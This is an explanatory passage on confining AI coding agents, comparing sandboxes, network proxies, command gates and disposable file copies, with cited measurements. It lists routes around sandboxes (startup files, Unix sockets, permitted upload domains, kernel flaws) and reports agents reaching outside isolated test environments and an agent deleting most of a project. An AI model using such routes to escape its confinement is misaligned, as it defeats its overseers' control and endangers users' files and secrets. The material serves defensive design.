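bubblewrap starts with an empty file tree in memory. The first option adds the whole disk as read-only, and `--bind` then makes the project directory writable. `--dev` and `--proc` supply special files that most programs need. `--unshare-pid` hides processes outside the sandbox, so the tests can't stop Ana's editor. `--unshare-net` leaves only a loopback device, which lets processes inside the sandbox connect to each other but not to other machines. `--new-session` separates the command from the user's terminal. bubblewrap also disables the mechanism by which programs such as `sudo` gain more rights than the user who starts them.

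According to its documentation, bubblewrap is a tool for constructing sandboxes, not a finished sandbox, and the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments. If the first option were `--bind` instead of `--ro-bind`, the tests could change any file that Ana can change.

### Landlock and system-call filters

Landlock, another Linux feature, leaves the process's view of the disk unchanged but blocks certain operations. A Landlock rule names a directory and the actions permitted in it and its subdirectories, such as reading, writing or deleting files. According to the kernel's documentation (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026), any process can restrict itself this way without administrator rights, and every process it starts afterwards inherits the restrictions. A restricted process can add restrictions but cannot remove them, and an operation succeeds only if every set of rules permits it.

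Landlock can also limit network connections, but only by port, not by domain. Most encrypted web traffic uses port 443, so a rule that allows this port to let a command reach GitHub also lets it reach an attacker's server.

System-call filters, known on Linux as seccomp, check each request that a process makes to the kernel. A filter can forbid a whole type of request, but it can't restrict which files a process opens. The request gives the file's path only as a memory address, and the filter can't read the memory at that address. Filters therefore work best alongside a feature that can restrict access by path.

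*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock, which limits access to directories and ports, with a filter for types of request that Landlock doesn't cover. When a decision depends on details known only at run time, such as the address a program is trying to connect to, the kernel pauses the process and notifies a supervisor outside the sandbox.

A gate can check text that differs from the text that takes effect, and the supervisor has to avoid the same problem. If it approved an address in the program's memory and let the request continue, another part of the program could change the address before the kernel read it. Sandlock therefore copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. This raised the median time for a small message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible increase compared with the time it takes to reach a server on the internet.

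### Seatbelt on macOS

Apple's equivalent is Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, so users don't need to install anything. The program that starts the command supplies a profile of permitted and forbidden operations, which the kernel enforces. OpenAI says Codex does this through the `sandbox-exec` tool, with a profile that matches the sandbox mode the user chose.

Seatbelt follows any links to a file's real location before comparing that location with its rules. On a Mac, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a rule that permits writing to `/tmp` has to name `/private/tmp`.

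macOS and Linux can also differ in how they protect files created during a session. Anthropic offers a separate program, the sandbox runtime, that runs the whole of Claude Code inside bubblewrap or Seatbelt and blocks changes to some sensitive files, such as a repository's Git hooks. According to Anthropic, macOS enforces this ban at each write, so it also covers repositories the agent downloads later. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files at launch, so the ban doesn't cover files created afterwards.

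### One blocked deletion

Suppose `BUILD` still holds a path from Ana's previous project, and the agent proposes `rm -r "$BUILD/out"`. With Claude Code's sandbox on, this happens on Linux:

1. Claude Code has bubblewrap set up a file tree in which `/home/ana/site` is writable and the rest of the disk is read-only. bubblewrap then starts Bash.
2. Bash replaces the variable and starts `rm` with the path `/home/ana/old-site/build/out`. `rm` inherits the same file tree.
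3. `rm` lists the files in that directory, which the sandbox permits because it only involves reading.
4. `rm` asks the kernel to delete the first file. The kernel finds that the file is in a read-only part of the tree, leaves it alone and returns an error.
5. `rm` fails in the same way on the remaining files, prints "Read-only file system" for each and exits with a failure status.
6. Claude Code passes these messages to the model, which can see that the path was wrong.

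Neither the gate nor the model needed the value of `BUILD`. But if the variable had pointed to the wrong directory inside the workspace, the deletion would have succeeded.

### One blocked connection

A sandbox can cut off the network, as Codex does by default. But developers often need a few outside services, such as a package registry. A proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs, lets them allow some domains and block the rest.

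Suppose a library that the tests load tries to send usage data to `stats.example.net`. On Linux, Claude Code handles it like this:

1. The tests run in a network namespace with no connection to other machines. The only way out is a Unix socket, a channel between processes on the same computer, which leads to a proxy outside the sandbox.
2. The library asks the proxy to connect to `stats.example.net`.
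3. The proxy compares the name with the list of permitted domains and doesn't find it. Claude Code asks Ana whether to allow the domain, and she refuses.
4. The proxy returns an error to the library without contacting the server.

A program that tries to connect directly instead of through the proxy also fails, because its namespace has no route to the internet. The list of domains therefore applies even to programs that don't use the proxy.

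Claude Code's list of allowed domains is empty by default, so it prompts the user about each new domain. An organisation can instead set it to block every domain that administrators haven't approved. Codex has a similar proxy, in which a ban always overrides a permission. It also blocks addresses on the user's own machine and private network, even if an allowed domain name resolves to one of them, unless the user makes an exception.

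A proxy can enforce more than a list of domain names. In Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, a dedicated proxy handles Git. The sandbox contains only a limited credential, and the proxy checks that a push goes to the configured branch before adding the real GitHub token. `git push` therefore works, but nothing inside the sandbox can read the token or use it elsewhere.

### Why files and the network both need limits

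File limits and network limits depend on each other. With file limits alone, a process that can read Ana's SSH keys, which let her log in to other machines, can send them anywhere. With network limits alone, a process can add a line to Bash's startup file, `~/.bashrc`. The next time Ana opens a terminal, Bash will run that line outside the sandbox with full network access.

Anthropic's default settings let commands read credential files, so the network limits are the main protection for secrets. Commands also inherit environment variables, which often contain keys. If the user permits a domain that accepts uploads, a command can send the keys there despite the file and network limits.

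A stricter arrangement sets different limits for different parts of a job. Sandlock can connect several commands with pipes and confine each one separately. For example, one command can read a private file but not use the network, while the next can use the network but not open the file. The second command still receives whatever the first sends through the pipe, so whoever writes the pipeline has to make sure the first command doesn't send secrets. Wang and Zheng also point out that some steps need private data, untrusted text and an outside connection all at once, and confining such a step can't separate the three.

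### Single commands, containers and virtual machines

The sandboxes described so far can confine a single command while the agent's own software runs outside. A container usually confines the whole session. It uses the same kernel features but has its own file tree, built from an image that contains the necessary programs. The user chooses which host directories to share with it. A virtual machine also has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Amazon uses one called Firecracker to run its customers' code.

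Google's gVisor is an intermediate form. It handles a container's system calls in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program on the host. This reduces the container's direct contact with the host's kernel, but some build tools run more slowly or don't work with gVisor.

Wang and Zheng list these approximate start-up times:

| Approach | Kernel | Files | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | the host's | the host's, within limits | 6 ms |
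| bubblewrap or Firejail | the host's | chosen directories of the host | 30 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | its own | its own disk | 100 ms |
| gVisor | a second kernel on top of the host's | its own image and shared directories | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | the host's | its own image and shared directories | 300 ms |

The benchmarks in their paper cover only Sandlock, which they built, and Docker in its usual form, so the other figures are best treated as rough. If each of 200 commands gets a fresh environment, Sandlock would add about 1.2 seconds in total and Docker about a minute. Start-up time hardly matters if a container stays open for the whole session.

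Setting up the environment is probably a greater burden on users. A container or virtual machine needs its own copies of tools, settings and logins, and it has to share files with the host. For *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Respondents listed file sharing and set-up among the obstacles. Prasakis recruited them informally, partly through personal contacts, so the percentage may be quite different among developers in general.

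Running the whole Claude Code session in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime applies the same limits to shell commands, file-editing tools, the user's hook scripts and MCP servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools. Of these, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The rest run directly on the host, so Anthropic considers the built-in sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work.

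The disadvantage is that the agent's login details are then inside the container too. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a container without its inner sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. The cloud version of Codex reduces this risk by splitting each job into two phases. The set-up phase can use the network and any secrets it needs to install software. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

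### Fewer prompts

In October 2025, Anthropic reported that permission prompts within the company had fallen by 84% with sandboxing. This fits how the sandbox works, since most of an agent's commands stay within the project and don't need a new domain, so they run without a prompt.

Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking, or sandbox them and still ask. The reduction in prompts comes from not asking. Anthropic didn't publish the number of users or describe how it made the comparison, and developers elsewhere may use more commands that need access outside the sandbox. The figure also predates auto mode, and users whose requests now mostly go to a reviewer model have far fewer prompts left to remove.

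Anthropic calls the reduction in prompts safe, but the figure doesn't measure how often a confined command damaged the project.

### Li's tests of Codex's sandbox

Li provides more direct evidence about damage. In November 2026, Li ran harmful commands in Codex's read-only sandbox on Linux, without any gate, and checked afterwards for lasting changes to files:

| Commands | Cases that changed files |
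|---|---|
| Attacks from published security advisories | 0 of 33 |
| Inspection tools used to write files or start programs | 0 of 55 |
| Changes to files and Git data in the workspace | 0 of 28 |

The middle row is the most informative because every vendor's checker had allowed some of the same 55 commands. The sandbox doesn't need rules for each tool's unusual options, since it blocks the write whichever option caused it.

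Li also tested the mode that permits writing in the workspace. None of 968 attack commands changed a file outside the workspace. Codex keeps the `.git` directory read-only even in this mode, and all eight attempts to change Git's data failed. All 20 attempts to change ordinary project files succeeded, as this mode allows. Some were destructive, including recursive deletions, so the sandbox protects the rest of the machine much better than it protects the project.

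These tests cover only one product's sandbox, and only lasting changes to files. Li ran them in containers without a network, so they don't show whether the sandbox blocks connections. Li also didn't measure whether a command could read a secret, or count how many harmless commands fail in the read-only sandbox, where a program that needs to write a cache or a temporary file may stop with an error.

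Wang and Zheng tested a wider range of Sandlock's limits, but with only ten cases. The sandbox blocked connections to unlisted hosts and reads outside the permitted directories, and it allowed permitted connections and reads. Ten cases chosen by the developers can show that the basic limits work, but not that they are hard to get around.

### Settings that permit too much

Many sandbox weaknesses come from the settings rather than from how the operating system enforces them. Developers often loosen the restrictions to make a tool work, and a single exception can remove much of the protection.

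A sandboxed command that can write to a directory of installed programs can replace one of them, and the replacement will run outside the sandbox the next time someone uses it. A command that can write to a start-up file such as `~/.bashrc` can similarly add code that will run outside the sandbox when the user next opens a shell. Claude Code automatically protects its own settings files so that a sandboxed command can't loosen the rules for later commands.

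A command may also be able to get around a sandbox through a Unix socket. Connecting to one doesn't change any file, so a read-only disk doesn't prevent it, but the program at the other end may have far more rights than the command. Access to Docker's socket, for example, amounts to control of the host. On Linux, Claude Code needs an optional system-call filter to block Unix sockets.

Codex users can make a similar mistake with the network. Network access and the proxy are separate settings, and if a user turns on only network access, commands can connect to any server.

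### Domains that carry data out

Permission to reach a domain covers everything the agent can do there. A user who allows `github.com` so that the agent can download code also allows it to upload data to any repository it has a credential for, including an attacker's. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains like this can let data leak.

Claude Code's built-in proxy also doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections. It allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that a program may be able to use a permitted name to reach a different server. OpenAI likewise says its domain-name checks reduce a related risk but don't eliminate it.

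Organisations can use a proxy that decrypts the traffic. Sandlock's proxy can then allow only certain types of request to certain addresses on a site. Every program in the sandbox has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read everything the programs send, including passwords.

### Commands and tools outside the sandbox

Some programs don't work in a sandbox. Docker's command-line tool is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests listing it as an exception, which lets it run unconfined. When another command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may propose rerunning it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission checks. Administrators can turn off these retries, but they can't stop developers from adding their own exceptions.

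If the packages the sandbox needs aren't installed, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unconfined. An administrator can configure it not to start in that case.

A command can get around a sandbox through the agent's other tools. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that a sandbox no longer protects completely if the confined program can use helper tools outside it. Codex's allow rules also let matching commands run outside the sandbox. In the version that Li tested, the sandbox stopped all 55 commands in the middle row of the table, but allow rules for common inspection tools would have let 39 of them run without it.

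### Flaws in the kernel

bubblewrap, Landlock, Seatbelt and ordinary containers all rely on the host's kernel to enforce the limits. The confined program makes system calls to that same kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of them may let the program escape. Wang and Zheng exclude such flaws from what Sandlock is meant to withstand, and recommend a microVM for deliberately hostile code from many users.

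A program in a virtual machine uses that machine's own kernel. To reach the host, it would also have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Prasakis regards containers as weaker than microVMs for this reason, but considers the comparison with Seatbelt unsettled because it depends on the kind of attack the user expects. A separate kernel does not stop a program from misusing a directory shared with write access or a permitted domain, since the program can use both without escaping the virtual machine.

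In 2026, agents being tested in environments meant to be isolated reached outside systems. Prasakis cites one such case, at OpenAI, as evidence that powerful agents are difficult to confine.

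## What command checks and sandboxes each leave open, and how they combine

Command gates and sandboxes fail on different commands, so each can cover some of the other's gaps. The table below compares three arrangements on the six commands from the opening session.

The gate alone runs commands it can show to be safe, blocks direct reads of credential files and sends the rest to Ana for approval, but it doesn't limit what a command can do once it runs. The sandbox alone runs every command immediately, but allows writes only in the workspace and blocks the network. Like Claude Code's default, it leaves the rest of the disk readable. With both, any command that runs is sandboxed, and Ana's approval is needed only for deletions in the workspace and requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits.

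| Command | Gate alone | Sandbox alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep -rn TODO src` | runs | runs | runs |
| `pytest` | asks Ana | runs, but can change only the workspace | runs, but can change only the workspace |
| `npm install` | asks Ana, then runs without limits | fails without a network | asks to reach the package registry, then runs with file limits |
| `rm -r "$BUILD/out"` | asks Ana, unless it knows `BUILD` | fails outside the workspace, succeeds inside | fails outside the workspace, asks Ana inside |
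| `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | refuses | prints the keys | refuses, but a script can still read the file |
| `git push` | asks Ana | fails without a network | asks Ana about this push |

`grep` runs in all three arrangements, and none of them checks its output for passwords or planted instructions.

The sandbox helps most with `pytest`, because it limits any damage from the tests to the project. The combined arrangement runs `pytest` in the sandbox without asking Ana, since she has no good way to decide whether to approve it.

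`npm install` needs the network, so a sandbox on its own blocks it. In the combined arrangement, Ana approves a connection to the package registry instead of letting the command run without limits. Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic, approving a new host adds it to the allowed list, and the tool then runs inside the sandbox. A package's installation script still can't write outside the workspace.

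The sandbox helps with the deletion only if `BUILD` points outside the workspace. A gate can stop a mistaken deletion inside the workspace, but only while it is switched on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

A gate can check commands for the path of the credentials file, but many don't. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate that refuses `rm -rf` and `git push` by default but lets `cat` run without a prompt. Even a gate that refuses this `cat` command may allow a script that opens the same file. The sandbox can stop the script from reading the file if its settings hide that file. In Claude Code, a single deny rule for reading the file blocks both the `cat` command and the script, because Claude Code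 merges such rules into the sandbox's configuration.

With `git push`, a sandbox can limit which server the command reaches, but only Ana knows whether she wants to publish the code yet.

The gate is therefore weakest when a command's effects depend on code that its text doesn't show, and the sandbox when the same operation can be either right or wrong. Both problems appear in the 290 reports of damaged or leaked files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 52 of them, a filter checked a command's text and missed its effect. In 41, a sandbox blocked legitimate work or failed to protect files within its limits. These are public complaints, so the counts don't measure how often either problem occurs in ordinary use.

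### Deciding what may cross the boundary

Once a sandbox is in place, the gate no longer has to prove most commands safe. In the earlier notation, B(κ) contains every effect that the sandbox's settings permit. If the policy Π also permits all those effects, every command is safe inside the sandbox, whatever its text. The gate only has to handle commands that need an effect outside B(κ) and stop effects that B(κ) includes but Π forbids, such as deleting Ana's source code.

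Codex is designed mainly for the first task. It prompts for approval before a command crosses the sandbox's boundary, unless an `allow` rule lets that command run outside the sandbox.

The argument for this design is that some commands can't work inside the sandbox's limits, and making an exception for one command exposes less than loosening the limits for all of them. Suppose Ana wants the agent to list pull requests with `gh`, which needs the network and her GitHub login. If she opened both to every command in the sandbox, the tests and every installation script could use them too. A rule for `gh pr list` gives access only to commands that start with those words. OpenAI says such a rule is often a better fit than broadly expanding access.

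The opposing principle is that approving a command should never loosen its confinement. A Codex allow rule lets a command run both without approval each time and outside the sandbox, though these are separate decisions. Suppose `pytest` fails because one test needs the network, and Codex asks to run it outside the sandbox. If Ana approves and saves the rule, every later test command that matches it will also run outside the sandbox, including those that would have worked inside it. Commands like `pytest` most need confinement, because the agent can change the code they run.

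Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions for agent software, supports a less strict form of this principle. Joshi considers it safer for a product's most permissive mode to skip approval prompts but keep the sandbox, though the products Joshi tested that have such a mode drop both. Under Joshi's rule for running commands outside the sandbox, a saved approval applies only to a command that matches it byte for byte, so changing one space or a server name triggers a new prompt.

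An exact match works well for `gh pr list`, whose arguments determine most of what it does, but it does little for `pytest`, because the same command can run different tests later. Joshi tested the rule only in Crewroom, a desktop product Joshi built, so there is no evidence yet of how many extra prompts it causes elsewhere.

A user can often avoid the choice by widening one of the sandbox's limits. If a tool needs to write to a directory outside the project, Anthropic recommends adding that directory to the sandbox's writable paths instead of excluding the tool from the sandbox. The sandbox still limits which other files and servers the tool can access.

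A few programs, such as Docker under Claude Code, don't work inside a sandbox. Joshi notes that programs that set up their own sandbox also fail, because sandboxes don't nest. If the product doesn't allow exceptions, the user may turn off the sandbox entirely, which is much worse than letting one program run outside it.

A practical compromise is to run a program outside the sandbox but require approval for its risky uses. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* does this for projects whose agents handle unpublished security reports. It runs `gh` outside Claude Code's sandbox because the program needs the login stored in the operating system's keyring. `gh` commands that change something on GitHub still require approval, and a deny rule blocks those that would print or refresh the login token.

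The exception applies only if every part of the line is a `cd` or `gh` command. If the agent adds a pipe or a redirection, the whole line runs in the sandbox, where `gh` fails. This is inconvenient, but it prevents other programs on the same line from running outside the sandbox. Magpie also provides small programs that perform fixed GitHub operations. Those that write always require approval, and an automatic check of the settings confirms that nobody has replaced the approval prompt with an allow rule.

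An allow rule that lifts the sandbox is therefore easier to justify for a command like `gh pr list`, because most of its effects are clear from its text and it wouldn't work inside the sandbox. When a program runs the project's own code, too little is clear from the command's text to justify lifting the sandbox.

### Approving changes instead of commands

The gate also has to stop unwanted changes inside the workspace, which is difficult because Ana has to predict what a command will do. Alternatively, the command can run on a disposable copy of the files, and Ana can then look at the changes and keep or discard them.

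The tool `try`, from the binpash project, does this for any Linux command. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*, explain how it works. If `BUILD` still points to Ana's old project, she would get something like this:

```
$ try rm -r "$BUILD/out"
/home/ana/old-site/build/out (deleted)
Apply these changes? [y/i/N]
```

`rm` has run, but the real directory is still there. `try` doesn't copy the whole disk first. It uses a union file system, which places an empty writable layer over the existing files and presents the two as one:

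1. When the command reads a file, it gets the original unless the upper layer contains a newer version.
2. When it changes a file, the new version goes into the upper layer.
3. When it deletes a file, a marker in the upper layer hides the original.
4. After the command finishes, `try` lists what is in the upper layer. If Ana accepts, it makes the same changes to the real files. If she declines, the real files stay as they were.

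`try` deals only with the actual state σ, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every starting state in Σ. `try` runs the command and shows the resulting changes to files, so nobody needs to specify `rm` or know the value of `BUILD`. Lamprou and colleagues demonstrate this with a language model's clean-up script that contains the same mistake as Steam's. The list of changes begins with the deletion of `/home`, and the user can reject the changes.

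Five scripts written by ChatGPT took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long under `try` as without it. A command that does almost nothing took 165 milliseconds, so 200 such commands would take about 33 seconds. Wrapping a whole session in `try`, instead of each command, avoids most of the added time. Some students have used it that way, inspecting all of an agent's changes at the end.

A single layer for the whole session makes it harder to undo one command and keep the rest. YoloFS, the file system built for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. Only the user can make the changes permanent.

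YoloFS's developers tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, it mistook the changes for part of its task, but they were still held for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less often with it.

Other agent software uses separate working copies. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), SWE-agent and OpenHands typically use a Git worktree, a second checkout of the same repository, which takes up extra space and suits text better than large binary files. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives each agent a copy that shares unchanged data with the original. Creating this copy took at most 6.28 milliseconds for 1,000 files on a Mac. Aegis OS then merges the agent's changes back, since someone else may have edited the original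 in the meantime.

### What discarding the copy can't undo

Discarding the copy restores files, but it can't recall anything the command has sent over the network. If an installation script uploads a key, the key has already left the machine when Ana gets the list of changes. Discarding the copy also can't undo a push, an email or a deletion in a database on another machine.

An older version of `try`'s documentation, *Do, or do not. There is no try*, warns against using `try` for commands the user doesn't already trust, because it permits all network calls. The current version of `try` can turn the network off, but then `npm install` can't download anything. *ShellVis* (2026), which uses a similar layer to show the effects of shell scripts as someone writes them, doesn't restrict the network. A disposable copy therefore needs to be combined with a sandbox's network limits, and Ana still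 has to approve in advance any connection those limits don't allow.

Reading a secret can't be undone either. After `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, the list of changed files is empty, but the keys are already in the conversation with the model. YoloFS therefore pauses when any program tries to open a protected file and asks the user about that path, instead of leaving the read for the final review. `try` can hide selected files from a command. Lamprou and colleagues tested this on five repositories whose Git hooks tried to copy the system's list of user accounts into a README file. With the list hidden, the commits succeeded and didn't include the account data.

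The review can also go wrong. A deletion is easy to judge from one line, but a package installation can change thousands of files, and a tired reviewer may accept them all. `try` has an optional module that asks a language model to summarise the changes, which shortens the list but makes the review depend on the summary. If Ana accepts a changed start-up file without noticing it, its code will later run on her real files. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` for accidents, not for programs that deliberately try to evade it.

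### What strict environments cost in completed tasks

The stricter the limits, the more often they block something the agent needs. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with 12 combinations of a language model and agent software. Each attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, three times under each of three policies:

- No restrictions: the agent had full administrative rights, could write anywhere and could use the whole internet.
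- Ordinary user: the agent lost its administrative rights, but the network and file system stayed open.
- Strict: the agent could also reach only a list of about 205 domains and write only in a few directories, and it had no way to regain administrative rights.

Under the strict policy, every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its average cost per task rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its average cost rose by 21.4%.

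Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict policy because they required something it forbids. These are the average results on the other 82:

| Outcome | No restrictions | Ordinary user | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrative rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. A developer's agent usually runs under an ordinary account already, so it may lose fewer points than the headline figures when file and network limits are added. But the strict policy's list of allowed domains is much more permissive than Codex's default, which blocks the network completely, so these results don't measure the effect of that default.

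The agents rarely gave up and usually looked for another way, such as building a tool from source when they couldn't install it. In a closer study of two tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost of a typical run roughly tripled, and these workarounds accounted for nearly all of the increase. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

The experiment probably overstates how much a well-designed combination of gate and sandbox would hinder agents. Davidovich and colleagues didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, and no reviewer could grant an exception. Runs that hit the network limit had 10.5 blocked attempts on average. An agent that knew about the limit could ask for access to the blocked domain instead of trying repeatedly, although nobody tested this. Joshi recommends that every refusal name the rule or person responsible and state that the action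 didn't happen, but leaves open whether this stops models from retrying.

The benchmark also slightly overstated the losses. In some runs the agent built the required tool in a directory where it was allowed to write, but the automatic grader checked only the usual location. Correcting the grader raised the success rate on one such task from 0% to 80.6%.

This evidence comes from one benchmark, and Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents, not how much harm they prevented. Their most useful result for a team choosing its limits is that the drop in success was predictable. They ran each task's known solution under the strict policy before looking at the agents' results. On the 50 tasks where the known solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 where it failed but another solution was possible, the rate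 fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A team could make a similar check by running its own build and test scripts in the sandbox before giving the work to an agent.
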